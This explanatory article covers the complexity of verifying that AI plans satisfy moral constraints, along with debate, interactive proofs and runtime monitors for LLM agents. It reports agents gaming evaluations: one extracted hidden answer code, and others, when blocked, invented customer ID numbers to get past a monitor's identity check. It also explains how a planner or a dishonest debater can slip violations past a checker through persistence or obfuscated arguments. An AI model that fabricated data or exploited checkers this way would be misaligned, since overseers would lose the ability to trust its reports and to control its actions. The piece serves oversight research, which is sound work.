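| Ordinary | 0.001–0.006 | 0.001 | 0.001–0.003 | 0.001–0.003 |
| Partial plans, all harms | 0.4–0.6 | 0.8–4.4 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Partial plans, first harm | 0.01–0.02 | 0.7–3.5 | 0.3 | over 3,600 |
| Partial plans, stored states | 5.2–9.3 | 0.3–8.1 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
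| Harm count, then full test | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 744–775 |
| Full test at the end only | 0.002–0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2–0.6 | 809–851 |

The ordinary planner's plans for the four problems took 8, 7, 5 and 5 steps. They crashed the train in the first problem and killed the cat in the others. The permissible plans took 10, 9, 22 and 22 steps, and every variant that finished found plans of these lengths.

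Problems 3 and 4 both need a 22-step plan, but checking the plan takes a fraction of a second for problem 3 and more than 12 minutes for problem 4. In problem 3, the permissible plan ends without any harmful fact, so it passes without the program checking any subplans. In problem 4, the train has crashed, and the program has to show that it also crashes in every subplan. It tried all 2²², or 4,194,304, at roughly 0.2 milliseconds each.

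Rejecting impermissible plans was much faster. With the distance estimate, the last variant in the table tested 5,619 plans for problem 4, and all but the final one were impermissible. The program tries the empty subplan first. The cat survives if the player does nothing, so one simulation was enough to reject a plan that killed it. The variants that test partial plans lost this advantage, because many partial plans in problem 4 are permissible and contain the crash. Even with perfect guidance, they would have had to check about 8.4 million subplans before reaching the solution.

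Most of those 12 minutes were unnecessary. The crash comes at step 1, when the player has taken at most one action, and nothing the player does later can undo it. Leaving out the first action and simulating the rest would have been enough to get the answer. Merging subplans that end in the same state would also have helped. A search without the distance estimate expanded only 26,330 states before it found the plan, so the four million subplans must lead to far fewer distinct states. The variant that stores states could have used this, but Benninger lists merging duplicates as future work. The timings therefore show how slow a simple program can be, but are little guide to how hard these four problems are.

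### Alternatives hidden by the encoding

Benninger also found that the test can miss harmless alternatives because of how a modeller writes the actions. In a small example, the player stands at the left end of a row. One crate is on the track above the middle square, and another is above the right-hand square. The plan is to move right twice and push the right-hand crate up onto the goal, and the train then hits the middle crate. Without the first move, the remaining "right, push up" would push the middle crate off the track in time.

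The checker missed this because the planning software had split "move right" into a separate action for each square. Without the first move, the player is not on the square where the second one starts, so the checker skips the second move and then the push. Benninger rewrote the actions so that "move right" works from any square, and the program rejected the plan and found a permissible one. But the planning software's preparation time rose from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds, so the main experiment used the original actions.

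The rewritten version may not be better. A push that clears the track only because the player is standing somewhere else is hardly a shortened form of the original plan. The definition of a subplan doesn't specify how much of an action's context belongs to the action, and a modeller who defines actions very specifically will get more lenient verdicts.

### Other implementations

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had timed their double-effect test a year earlier on two trolley cases with one action each. Simulating the action took 1.1 seconds for the switch and 0.8 seconds for the push. Checking whether the death was a means took another 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push. These times are short, but a single action has no combinations of steps to search.

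*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner for choices under moral uncertainty. In its example, a diabetic named Hal has run out of insulin and can wait for a delivery or take some from Carla, who may need it herself. The planner compares the possible courses of events under each policy and checks whether Hal would have reason to regret his choice. On a task with 286 combinations of state and time, it took 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop. But a policy can have exponentially many courses of events, so the paper predicts exponential growth in time and memory and recommends the planner only for small problems.

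The search for redundant steps, which also goes through subplans, gives better evidence about long plans. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2023) turned this search into an ordinary planning task in *Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning*. A counter records the position in the original plan, and at each position the planner either performs the action or skips it. The same construction would work for do-no-harm if the goal were changed to the absence of one harmful fact and the counter also triggered the exogenous events. A planner that recognises states it has already visited would then do the merging that Benninger's program lacked.

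Many of the benchmark plans that Salerno and colleagues handled with this approach had hundreds of steps, and the longest had 4,976. A fast preliminary check helped a great deal by identifying actions that no reduced plan can omit. If only one action in the plan produces a fact that the goal needs, that action is indispensable, and the same reasoning applies to its own preconditions. On average, this check showed that about 58% of a plan's actions were indispensable. A stronger version, which also covers cases where one indispensable action undoes a needed fact and only one later action restores it, raised the share to more than 85%. The check would help less with a harm test, because a subplan that avoids the harm doesn't have to reach the goal, which makes far fewer actions indispensable.

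How hard an instance is also depends on the method. Salerno and colleagues took a task in which a robot visits every square of a grid and added fuel that runs out after each move. The older method, which translates the problem into a logical formula, ran out of memory on all of these tasks, while the planning method solved them all.

### Two kinds of error

A check is sound if it never passes an impermissible plan and complete if it never rejects a permissible one. A fast check that is not exact lacks at least one of these guarantees.

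| Fast check | Principle it stands in for | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan ends with no harmful fact | do-no-harm | yes | no |
| A sample of subplans | do-no-harm | no | yes |
| No action directly produces a harm | do-no-harm | no | no |
| A list of rival plans | utilitarian | no | yes |
| A model with fewer obstacles | utilitarian | yes | no |
| A short horizon | utilitarian | no | no |

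A sound check and a complete check for the same principle work well together. A plan that passes the sound check is permissible, and one that fails the complete check is impermissible, so only the remaining plans need the full test. Benninger's program did this in effect. It passed plans that ended without harm, rejected those that did worse than the empty subplan, and spent nearly all its time on the one plan that neither check could settle.

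Rules can also stand in for a principle. In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), a language model turns broad principles such as privacy into specific rules for a planner, and a person reviews and ranks them. A planner can check such rules quickly, but they may be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. "Never enter an occupied bathroom" would protect privacy on most days, but it would also stop a care robot from helping someone who had fallen in the shower. It would not stop the robot from filming through the open door.

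### Sampling subplans

Testing a random sample of subplans works well if enough of them reveal the harm. If 1% do, 299 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one that does, however long the plan is.

Random sampling works badly if very few subplans are the kind the checker is looking for. Suppose the robot at the open gate beside the busy road sends *shut* once and then *open* 21 times. This 22-action plan has 4,194,304 subplans, and only one of them, *shut* alone, keeps the gate shut. A sample of 10,000 has about a 0.24% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the checker would need about 12.6 million draws, about three times the number of subplans, because random draws can repeat.

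A checker can choose its sample more cleverly by simulating what would have happened if the robot had stopped after each step. This takes at most 22 more simulations and catches the gate plan, but it misses other plans. Suppose the robot puts two wedges under the open gate, then pushes the gate and fails to shut it. The push would have shut the gate if the robot had left out both wedges. Stopping early doesn't reveal this because the push comes last, and leaving out one wedge doesn't reveal it because the other still holds the gate. Every fixed way of choosing subplans misses some cases like this.

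*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* also proposes random sampling, but of the courses of events that a policy may lead to. Sampling is more promising there than under do-no-harm, where a single subplan can reverse the verdict. Each outcome's contribution to a policy's score depends on its probability, so an outcome too rare to appear in the sample usually matters little.

### Counting harms

Some heuristics count harmful facts regardless of who caused them. Requiring the count to be zero is sound, but it would reject the 22-step plan in problem 4 even though that plan had nothing to do with the crash. A more lenient rule could require the plan to end with no more harmful facts than inaction would. This rule would never reject a plan that do-no-harm permits, but it would permit pulling the lever in the trolley case. The model represents the five deaths as one harmful fact and the man's death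 as another, so pulling the lever leaves the count unchanged even though it kills the man.

Benninger used the count only to guide the search and ran the full test afterwards, so an inaccurate count could waste time but could not change a verdict. In problem 4, every plan's count was too high by the same amount, which did not affect the search. If the unavoidable crash came at step 15, the count would penalise every partial plan that had got that far, and the search would spend longer on shorter ones. The guidance reduced the number of plans that needed the full test from 5,619 to one, but it did not make that test any faster, and the total time fell by only about 4%.

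The check that Krarup and colleagues built into a planner rejects any plan in which an action directly produces harm. It misses delayed harm and also rejects some plans that do-no-harm permits. For example, suppose a robot switches on a bedroom light at 6:59, when a timer would have switched it on at 7:00. The room ends up lit in every subplan, so do-no-harm permits the plan, but the check rejects it.

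### Coarser models and shorter horizons

A verifier can also make the model smaller. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) describe a trade-off between how many people and relationships a model distinguishes and how far ahead it looks. They make the simplifying assumption that simulating b elements for H steps takes computation proportional to b × Hᵖ, where p is at least 1. If p = 1 and the amount of computation is fixed, doubling the number of elements halves the number of steps the model can simulate.

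Their example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or also sanction the connector. Sanctioning all three reduces polarisation at first, but resentment builds later.

| Steps considered | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| no limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

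With a horizon of two steps, a utilitarian check would pass the worse of these two options and reject the better one. A less detailed model also leads to the wrong choice. If the model merges the extremists and the connector into one group, it has to treat all three alike and can't represent sanctioning only the extremists. The check then passes the harsher sanction because the better option is missing from the model.

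Combining several people into one fact can also hide harm. Suppose a hospital model has a single fact for "someone on the ward is cold". A robot takes a blanket from a warm patient and gives it to a cold one, which leaves the first patient cold. Someone is cold whether or not the robot acts, so the plan passes the do-no-harm check. If the model had a separate fact for each patient, the plan would fail, because the first patient would have stayed warm without the robot.

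Leaving out obstacles has the opposite effect. If a model ignores whether the robot has the key to a safe, every state the robot can reach in reality is also reachable in the model, along with some it can't reach in reality. A plan that is best in the simpler model is therefore also best in the full one, which makes the check sound. But the check will reject the plan of a robot that leaves the safe shut because it has no key.

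A verifier that compares a plan only with a list of alternatives may approve a plan that a full check would reject. Grandi and colleagues showed that comparing two given plans is quick, so a verifier can compare a proposal with a hundred others. But if two people could be rescued from a burning house and none of the hundred plans rescues both, a plan that rescues only one will pass. The check is also worth little if the agent writes the list, since the agent can leave out any plan better than its own.

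### Guarantees for approximate answers

An approximation algorithm comes with a proven limit on how far its answer can be from the best one. Stenseke points out that someone then has to justify accepting an answer that far from the best. If the best option has a moral value of 100, it isn't obvious that an option with a value of 50 is close enough.

The natural quantity to approximate for do-no-harm is the largest number of the plan's harmful facts that any one subplan avoids, which Benninger's planners minimise. An estimate that is correct to within a factor of 1,000 must still be 0 exactly when the true number is 0, so it answers the coNP-complete question of whether that number is 0. An estimate that may be off by up to 400 is no easier to compute. The 3-SAT proof can be modified so that 1,000 harmful facts depend on the formula instead of one. The true number is then either 0 or 1,000,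 so an estimate within 400 is enough to distinguish the two cases.

Fixed-parameter algorithms are more useful here. Their running time may grow exponentially in one number, the parameter, but only polynomially in the size of the input. For do-no-harm, one such parameter is the number of actions that can affect a harmful fact. A program can find these actions by working backwards from the harm to the variables it depends on, then to the variables those depend on. If only 15 of a plan's 1,000 actions matter, 2^15 (32,768) simulations give an exact answer. A refinement that also ignored everything after an irreversible harm would leave at most one action to consider in Benninger's problem 4.

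Olz and Bercher also found a fixed-parameter algorithm for their problem of removing a step from a partially ordered plan. The number of deletions a checker allows is a less promising parameter. Suppose an alarm wakes a patient if all the devices in any one of several groups are on. Finding k devices to leave off so that the patient stays asleep is the "hitting set" problem. A fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in a large class called W[2].

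### Typical plans and plans that exploit the checker

Worst-case results concern inputs constructed to be difficult, and neither Sokoban nor the benchmark plans of Salerno and colleagues were constructed that way. But a planner that searches for plans a checker will accept does not produce typical plans, so it matters which plans it tends to find.

A planner has little reason to produce plans that are computationally hard to check. Comparing a plan with inaction catches every harm the plan newly causes. The do-no-harm test is hard only for harms that would have happened anyway, so a planner cannot use this difficulty to get a new harm past the checker. In principle, a software agent could write a plan in which the actions left after some are deleted spell out a number, and the harm disappears only if that number is a factor of a product too large for anyone to factor. The harm would then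 count as avoidable even though nobody could have known how to avoid it, but it is hard to see what the agent would gain.

How the checker treats unfinished checks could change this. If it blocks every plan it cannot finish checking within the time limit, the planner will tend towards plans that are easy to check. If it allows those plans, plans that are hard to check have an advantage.

A more realistic danger is that the search will find impermissible plans that the checker wrongly accepts. When Benninger's program rejected a plan because it killed the cat, the distance estimate still favoured the same shortcut, so the planner proposed near-copies, such as the same plan with a pause just before the cat died. Without any deception, it proposed 5,618 impermissible plans for problem 4 before it found a permissible one. If a faster check had missed one impermissible plan in a thousand, independently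 each time, there would have been a 99.6% chance that at least one of the 5,618 passed, and the planner would have stopped at the first that did. An error rate measured on ordinary plans can therefore be far too optimistic for a planner that keeps trying until something passes.

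## Can the planner be made to prove that its plan is permissible?

An overseer who cannot run the full test could accept only plans that come with evidence, which would shift the work to the planner. But for the harder moral tests, evidence against a plan is much easier to give than evidence for it.

Under the do-no-harm principle, permissible plans can't all have short proofs of permissibility that can be checked quickly unless NP = coNP, because the test is coNP-complete. Violations do have such proofs. Under the utilitarian test, even a violation may lack a short proof, because the better plan that would demonstrate it can be exponentially long.

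An overseer can therefore reward a second AI system, the planner's rival, for finding violations. If the rival points out that *shut* alone would have kept the gate shut, the overseer can confirm this with two simulations, without having to trust the rival. This check is complete, meaning that every permissible plan passes, because a false accusation fails in simulation. It isn't sound, because an impermissible plan can also pass if the rival misses the violation or doesn't report it.

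### Proofs that no violation exists

If the rival finds no violation, the overseer can ask the planner to prove that none exists. For do-no-harm, a program can translate "some subplan avoids this harm" into a logical formula. One variable for each action records whether the subplan keeps it, and others record which facts hold at each step. The plan is permissible if this formula is unsatisfiable for every harmful fact in the final state.

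A proof of unsatisfiability is a list of new clauses, each of which a simple program can derive from the ones before. Take the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". The first line of the proof is "a", because if a were false, the first clause would make b true and the second would make it false. The second line is a contradiction, because if a is true, the third clause makes b true and the fourth makes it false. According to Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, SAT competitions require solvers to produce proofs of this kind, and programmers have formally verified some of the programs that check them.

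A proof can be far shorter than a list of subplans. Benninger's program simulated over four million subplans to show that a train crash was unavoidable, but a proof would need to cover only the player's first action, because nothing later can undo the crash.

Other proofs are enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a problem about Pythagorean triples, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. A proof's length also depends on which rules it can use. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that resolution, a standard set of rules, needs exponentially long proofs to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes, one per hole. Rules that allow adding inequalities give short proofs of the same fact. But no set of rules gives short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula unless NP = coNP.

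The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 put a new upper limit on proof length, because a complete record of a run is a proof. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), but calculates that no algorithm of this type gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that a weaker assumption than the Exponential Time Hypothesis is still plausible, one that rules out any algorithm running in time 2 to the power n^(1−ε) for a constant ε above 0. Short proofs could exist even if this assumption holds, because it limits only the time needed to find the answer.

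### Certificates that no better plan exists

Dold and colleagues designed certificates for the claim that a planning task has no plan below a given cost. The planner supplies a property of the state and the cost so far, and proves three things about it:

1. The property holds at the start, when the cost is 0.
2. No action within the cost limit can make it false.
3. It is false in every goal state that the agent reaches below the limit.

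The safe with 30 switches has a very short certificate. Each action costs 1, and the property is that the binary number on the switches is no larger than the cost so far. Both start at 0, and setting a switch raises both by 1. Turning on all the switches therefore takes at least 2³⁰ − 1 actions. A robot with a shorter horizon can't open the safe, so doing nothing is permissible.

Dold and colleagues modified A*, a standard planning algorithm, to write a certificate as it searches. This slows the search by only a constant factor if proving each of the algorithm's distance estimates takes about as much computation as making it. But the certificate has an entry for every state the search has processed, so searching a billion states produces at least a billion entries. The overseer doesn't have to trust the planner but still has a lot to check. Unless NP = PSPACE, some tasks have no certificate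 of polynomial length.

### Asking random questions

An overseer who can question the planner needs to read much less. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier, who asks randomly chosen questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE, including the utilitarian and Asimovian tests, has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier.

Suppose the prover claims that for every x there is a y such that x and y are both true. This is wrong, because x might be false. The verifier turns the claim into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, "there is a y" becomes the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, and "for every x" becomes the product over x = 0 and x = 1. The result is 0 exactly when the claim is false. Here the sum is 0 + x = x, and the product is 0 × 1 = 0. A lying prover has to hide this:

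1. The prover claims that the result is 2. The verifier asks for the sum as a function of x. The true answer, x, would expose the lie, so the prover answers 2 − x, whose values at 0 and 1 multiply to 2.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The prover now has to defend the value 2 − 5 = −3, although the true sum is 5.
3. The verifier asks for 5 "and" y as a function of y. The values at 0 and 1 must add up to −3, so the prover answers −3y instead of 5y.
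4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and calculates 5 × 7 = 35. The prover's function gives −21, so the verifier rejects the claim.

Each lie forces the prover to tell another, until the verifier can check one directly. The prover escapes detection only by luck, since 2 − x equals x only at x = 1, and −3y equals 5y only at y = 0. If the verifier picks from 101 numbers, the chance of escaping is at most 2 in 101. In practice the verifier picks from far more numbers and does all the arithmetic modulo a large prime. Longer formulas need more rounds and some extra steps to keep the powers of the variables low, but the verifier's work stays polynomial.

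With 60 variables, the prover may have to add up 2⁶⁰ terms. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) reduces this work for claims about how many assignments satisfy a formula with relatively few clauses.

The method also requires a formula in which the verifier can replace "true" or "false" with numbers like 5. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem fails if the computation can consult a black box, such as human judgement. A person can say whether it is bad that a patient is frightened, but not how bad it would be if "frightened" had the value 5. Interactive proofs therefore suit Lindner and colleagues' models, where every moral value is a number in a table, but not an overseer who judges cases one by one.

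### Letting two systems argue

A second prover removes this obstacle. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which system was more truthful and useful. They proved that if both systems play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE this way.

In the safe example, the rival claims that a sequence of 2³⁰ actions opens the safe. Nobody could read a sequence that long, so the rival states only how the switches would be set halfway through. The planner picks the half it considers impossible, the rival states the settings at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until, after 30 rounds, a single action is left for the judge to check. If the sequence exists, the rival can win by giving the true settings every time. If it doesn't, at least one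 half is impossible in every round, and the planner wins by always picking an impossible half. The judge can therefore find out whether a better plan exists by checking one action.

Picking the impossible half can be as hard as planning itself. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents that disagreed about the digit chose the pixels.

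Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) made the debaters' task realistic with doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The planner writes out its whole argument, the rival points to one step, and the judge checks that step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated that the judge has to read only log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation with s elementary steps, or 23 bits for a million steps.

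The 2023 protocol requires an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. The short proof about the train crash qualifies, but an argument that goes through every subplan of a 1,000-action plan does not.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debaters can avoid writing everything out by breaking a claim into parts and expanding only one, but a dishonest debater can exploit this. In the earlier example, the plan's subplans spell out numbers, and a harm disappears only if the number is a factor of a huge product of two primes. The planner claims that no subplan avoids the harm. It divides the possible numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows that the product isn't prime, so both systems know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the rival can't tell which without factoring the product, so it will probably challenge a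 true claim and lose. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it had come up in experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of the debate to deal with this problem. The rival assigns a probability to each claim, and the planner has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If the rival gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor, the planner can't do much better than guess, and the range it picks probably has no factor. The rival's estimate is then off by only 10 percentage points, and by only one point after the next division. The planner's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains little by hiding the flaw.

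The tradeoff is that an honest planner can lose if its argument depends on many parts all being exactly right. In the terms used for fast checks, the protocol is sound on average but not complete. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined this dependence, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) measures how delicate an argument is. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and a debater says two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies the debater counts as support must be wrong, so one random check has at least a 25% chance of finding one. But if the debater says 50 of 99 studies support it, a single error could reverse the result, and the opponent has to check all 50. In the paper's protocol, the opponent can win by showing that an argument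 is this delicate. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, not only on average.

Do-no-harm tends to lead to extremely delicate arguments, in which one exception makes a claim false. For example, the claim that the harm remains in every subplan is false if a single subplan avoids it. Repeatedly halving the set of subplans doesn't help, because the opponent has to guess each time which half contains the exception. For the 22-action gate plan, the opponent would guess right every time with a probability of 1 in 4,194,304, which is no better than drawing subplans at random. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do better if it treats the judge as a black box and the question has no less delicate argument. The train crash has a less delicate argument, because the player could do nothing about it after step 1.

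### One untrusted system

Debate also assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces them with a single untrusted prover, but only for certain computations. In the main case, the result must stay the same even if a small share of the answers from people or databases is wrong. A prover can change such a result only by falsifying many answers, and random checks will find some of them.

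*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the work of verification when an overseer can save and restore an AI system's state. The overseer asks one question, rewinds the system and asks another, so the system can't adapt its second answer to the first question. In a test with an image classifier as the judge, the verifier needed a median of about 76 of the classifier's answers, while direct evaluation needed up to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. The guarantee fails if the system can store notes that rewinding doesn't erase, which is a risk with software agents because many can write files.

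These methods suit claims about averages. If a policy harms one patient in 200 and the limit is one in 100, changing a few answers won't change the verdict. The methods don't suit a do-no-harm constraint, because a single subplan can determine whether the plan satisfies it.

### What the judge has to get right

A debate usually ends with the judge answering one small question, so occasional random mistakes by the judge rarely change the result. But moral mistakes are often systematic, and a debater trained to win will steer the debate towards questions the judge gets wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work when the judge is always wrong about some questions.

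People also disagree about morality. The 2023 protocol allows for this by having the debater predict what share of people would agree with a judgement. If the opponent objects, the overseer polls people and compares the result with the prediction. In a moral debate, this would show how many people think it wrong to push the man off the footbridge, but not whether it is wrong. The poll would also have to be huge. Even in a favourable case, the published protocol checks predictions to within one part in 600, using about 20 million answers. Ordinary polling statistics suggest that about 350,000 would be enough for 95% confidence at that precision.

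Experiments on debate give limited guidance. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debates in which the debaters quoted evidence and the judge could respond between turns. It got better results than an earlier experiment, in which debate had not significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Tests with language models as debaters and judges have also shown some benefit on standard datasets. But these datasets come with correct answers, which nobody has for moral questions such as how much a patient's fear matters.

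The planner and its rival also need an agreed formal statement of the moral question. In the fever case, the planner can truthfully argue that the patient would have had the fever without treatment, and the rival that the fever would have been gone if the robot had stopped after drug A instead of giving drug B, which brought it back. These arguments compare the outcome with different baselines, so the debate can't expose a flaw in either one unless the overseer has already chosen which baseline to use.

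## What does this mean for overseeing AI agents on long tasks?

Every test described so far starts from a planning task, in which someone has already listed the variables, the effects of each action and the harmful facts. A language-model agent does not come with these lists. It is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a web browser, a database or a robot arm. The model writes a tool call, such as an instruction to cancel an order, and a program carries it out. The model then reads the result and writes the next call. It may make a plan first, but it revises the plan as results come in.

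The hardness theorems still apply. An agent that can edit files or operate switches can face any of the planning tasks in the proofs, so a checker that was quick and correct for all such agents would be so for those tasks too. The more encouraging parts of the theorems depend on having a model to simulate. Do-no-harm is in coNP because two simulations are enough to confirm a violation, but an overseer without a model can't run them. If an agent emails a customer about a late delivery and she closes her account, the overseer can't rerun the day without the email to see whether she would have stayed.

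Inside a computer, the overseer can often rerun a task by restoring a copy of the files and repeating the agent's calls with some left out. After leaving out a call, the overseer can either repeat the other recorded calls unchanged, as in Lindner and colleagues' subplans, or let the agent carry on freely from that point. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's photos to free up disk space. If the overseer leaves out the deletion and lets the agent continue, the agent may notice that the disk is still full and delete the photos with another command. The loss then looks unavoidable, so an agent could pass the test by persisting until it does the damage some other way. If the overseer instead repeats only the other recorded calls, the photos survive, which correctly shows that the deletion caused the loss.

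### Tasks that take a person a week

The nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and agents usually work several times faster.

METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

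Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates, and agents do worse on ordinary work than on tasks that a program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The companies' models managed real tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively, at an 80% success rate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. An overseer still has to prepare for long runs, including those that go wrong, and a task with 300 actions has more than 10⁹⁰ subplans.

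Agents also exploit weaknesses in the tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's measured time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. An agent that looks for gaps in a programming test may also look for gaps in a test of whether its plan satisfies moral constraints.

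### From words to rules

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies related to keeping language-model agents within rules. It divides this work into three stages. Specification turns a requirement in ordinary language into a formal rule, verification checks a plan against the rule, and enforcement intervenes when the plan breaks it.

They consider specification the bottleneck. On the Planetarium benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into the standard planning language PDDL. Its translations were grammatical 96.1% of the time but matched the intended problem only 24.8% of the time. The best model with additional training for the task produced a match 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better. Dantas and colleagues report that translations into temporal logic were correct between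 44.4% and 86.11% of the time, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

A checker given the wrong rule can correctly prove that a harmful plan satisfies it. For example, the rule that an agent must report every error, immediately or later, is G(error → F report) in LTLf. A translator might instead write F error → F report. This formula is also grammatical and looks similar, but a single report satisfies it, even if the agent sends that report before any error occurs.

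Moral requirements are even harder to translate, because there is often no reference answer to compare the translation with. Planetarium can score a model because someone has written down the right planning problem, but nobody has done that for "don't harm the patient". Applying a correct rule also requires correct facts. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a company optimise a protein interaction for a medicine. The work seems harmless, but it could become dangerous if a pathogen emerges that relies on a similar interaction.

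### How the cost of checking grows

Dantas and colleagues also compare how much work different methods need as plans get longer and more agents take part.

| Method | How the work grows | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Watch each action as it comes | constant per action | milliseconds per rule |
| Check a fixed workflow chart | in proportion to the chart, for a fixed rule | 5,000 nodes in under a second |
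| Check every run that a model of one agent allows | in proportion to the model, but exponential in the rule's length | 5 to 30 actions |
| Check several agents running together | PSPACE-complete | no tests |
| Find out what a group of agents can force, if they can't see each other's state | undecidable | none possible in general |

The limit of 5 to 30 actions does not apply to a recorded run, which is a single sequence of events. In a model that covers every possible run, the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. The undecidability result assumes that agents can remember everything however long they run, which no real agent can do.

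Checking a workflow chart in advance is quick and covers every path through it, but most agents on open-ended tasks don't follow such a chart. Dantas and colleagues recommend monitoring these agents during the run. A monitor checks each action before it happens without needing the rest of the plan, but this also means it can't determine where the action is leading.

### Blocking unsafe actions

One such monitor, ProbGuard, learns from earlier runs how an agent usually moves between kinds of situations and warns when a violation becomes likely. In a study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. More than a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, which may be acceptable when the risk is spilled water but not when it involves a gas stove.

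Dantas and colleagues describe another study, with a worse outcome, that used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers under written company policies. The monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked an agent, it often invented a customer's identification number to get past the identity check, then invented another when the monitor blocked that too.

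A monitor, like a plan checker, is more likely to fail when an agent keeps trying. If it has a 94% chance of stopping each attempt, it has only a 29% chance of stopping 20 independent attempts in a row. Dantas and colleagues suggest a further cause, which no study has yet tested. A refusal may put the model in a situation it rarely met in training, where it makes more mistakes, and those mistakes lead to even less familiar situations.

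The 5% figure probably depends on the agents as well as the monitor. The study used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In a separate test, a larger model with no monitor completed only about a quarter of the benchmark's retail tasks within the rules.

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence with GRADE, a scale from medical research. Two of the nine main claims they assess get the second-highest rating, "Moderate". One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and the other is that models translate sentences into grammatical temporal logic more than 90% of the time. The other seven get the lowest rating, "Very Low", including the claims about PDDL translation and the τ-Bench study. The evidence on ProbGuard also gets "Very Low".

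That rating means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one, but it doesn't mean there is no effect. One person selected the review's studies, and a later check found 11 relevant ones it had missed. Despite these weaknesses, the review is good evidence that an overseer should count safely completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

### Enforcing rules while the agent writes

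Refusing an action leaves the agent to find another way. Agent-C, a system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, steers the model towards a permitted action instead. Its rules can require one call to come before or after another, and can refer to the contents of a database. It works as follows:

1. Agent-C keeps a trace of every tool call, its result and the relevant state of the tools.
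2. As the model writes a new call, Agent-C works out which tool and inputs the model is choosing.
3. It turns the rules, the trace and the new call into a logical formula. An SMT solver, which resembles a SAT solver but also handles numbers and text, determines whether adding the call would break a rule.
4. If it would, Agent-C makes the model rewrite the call and lowers the chance of the same choice. This continues until the call complies or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

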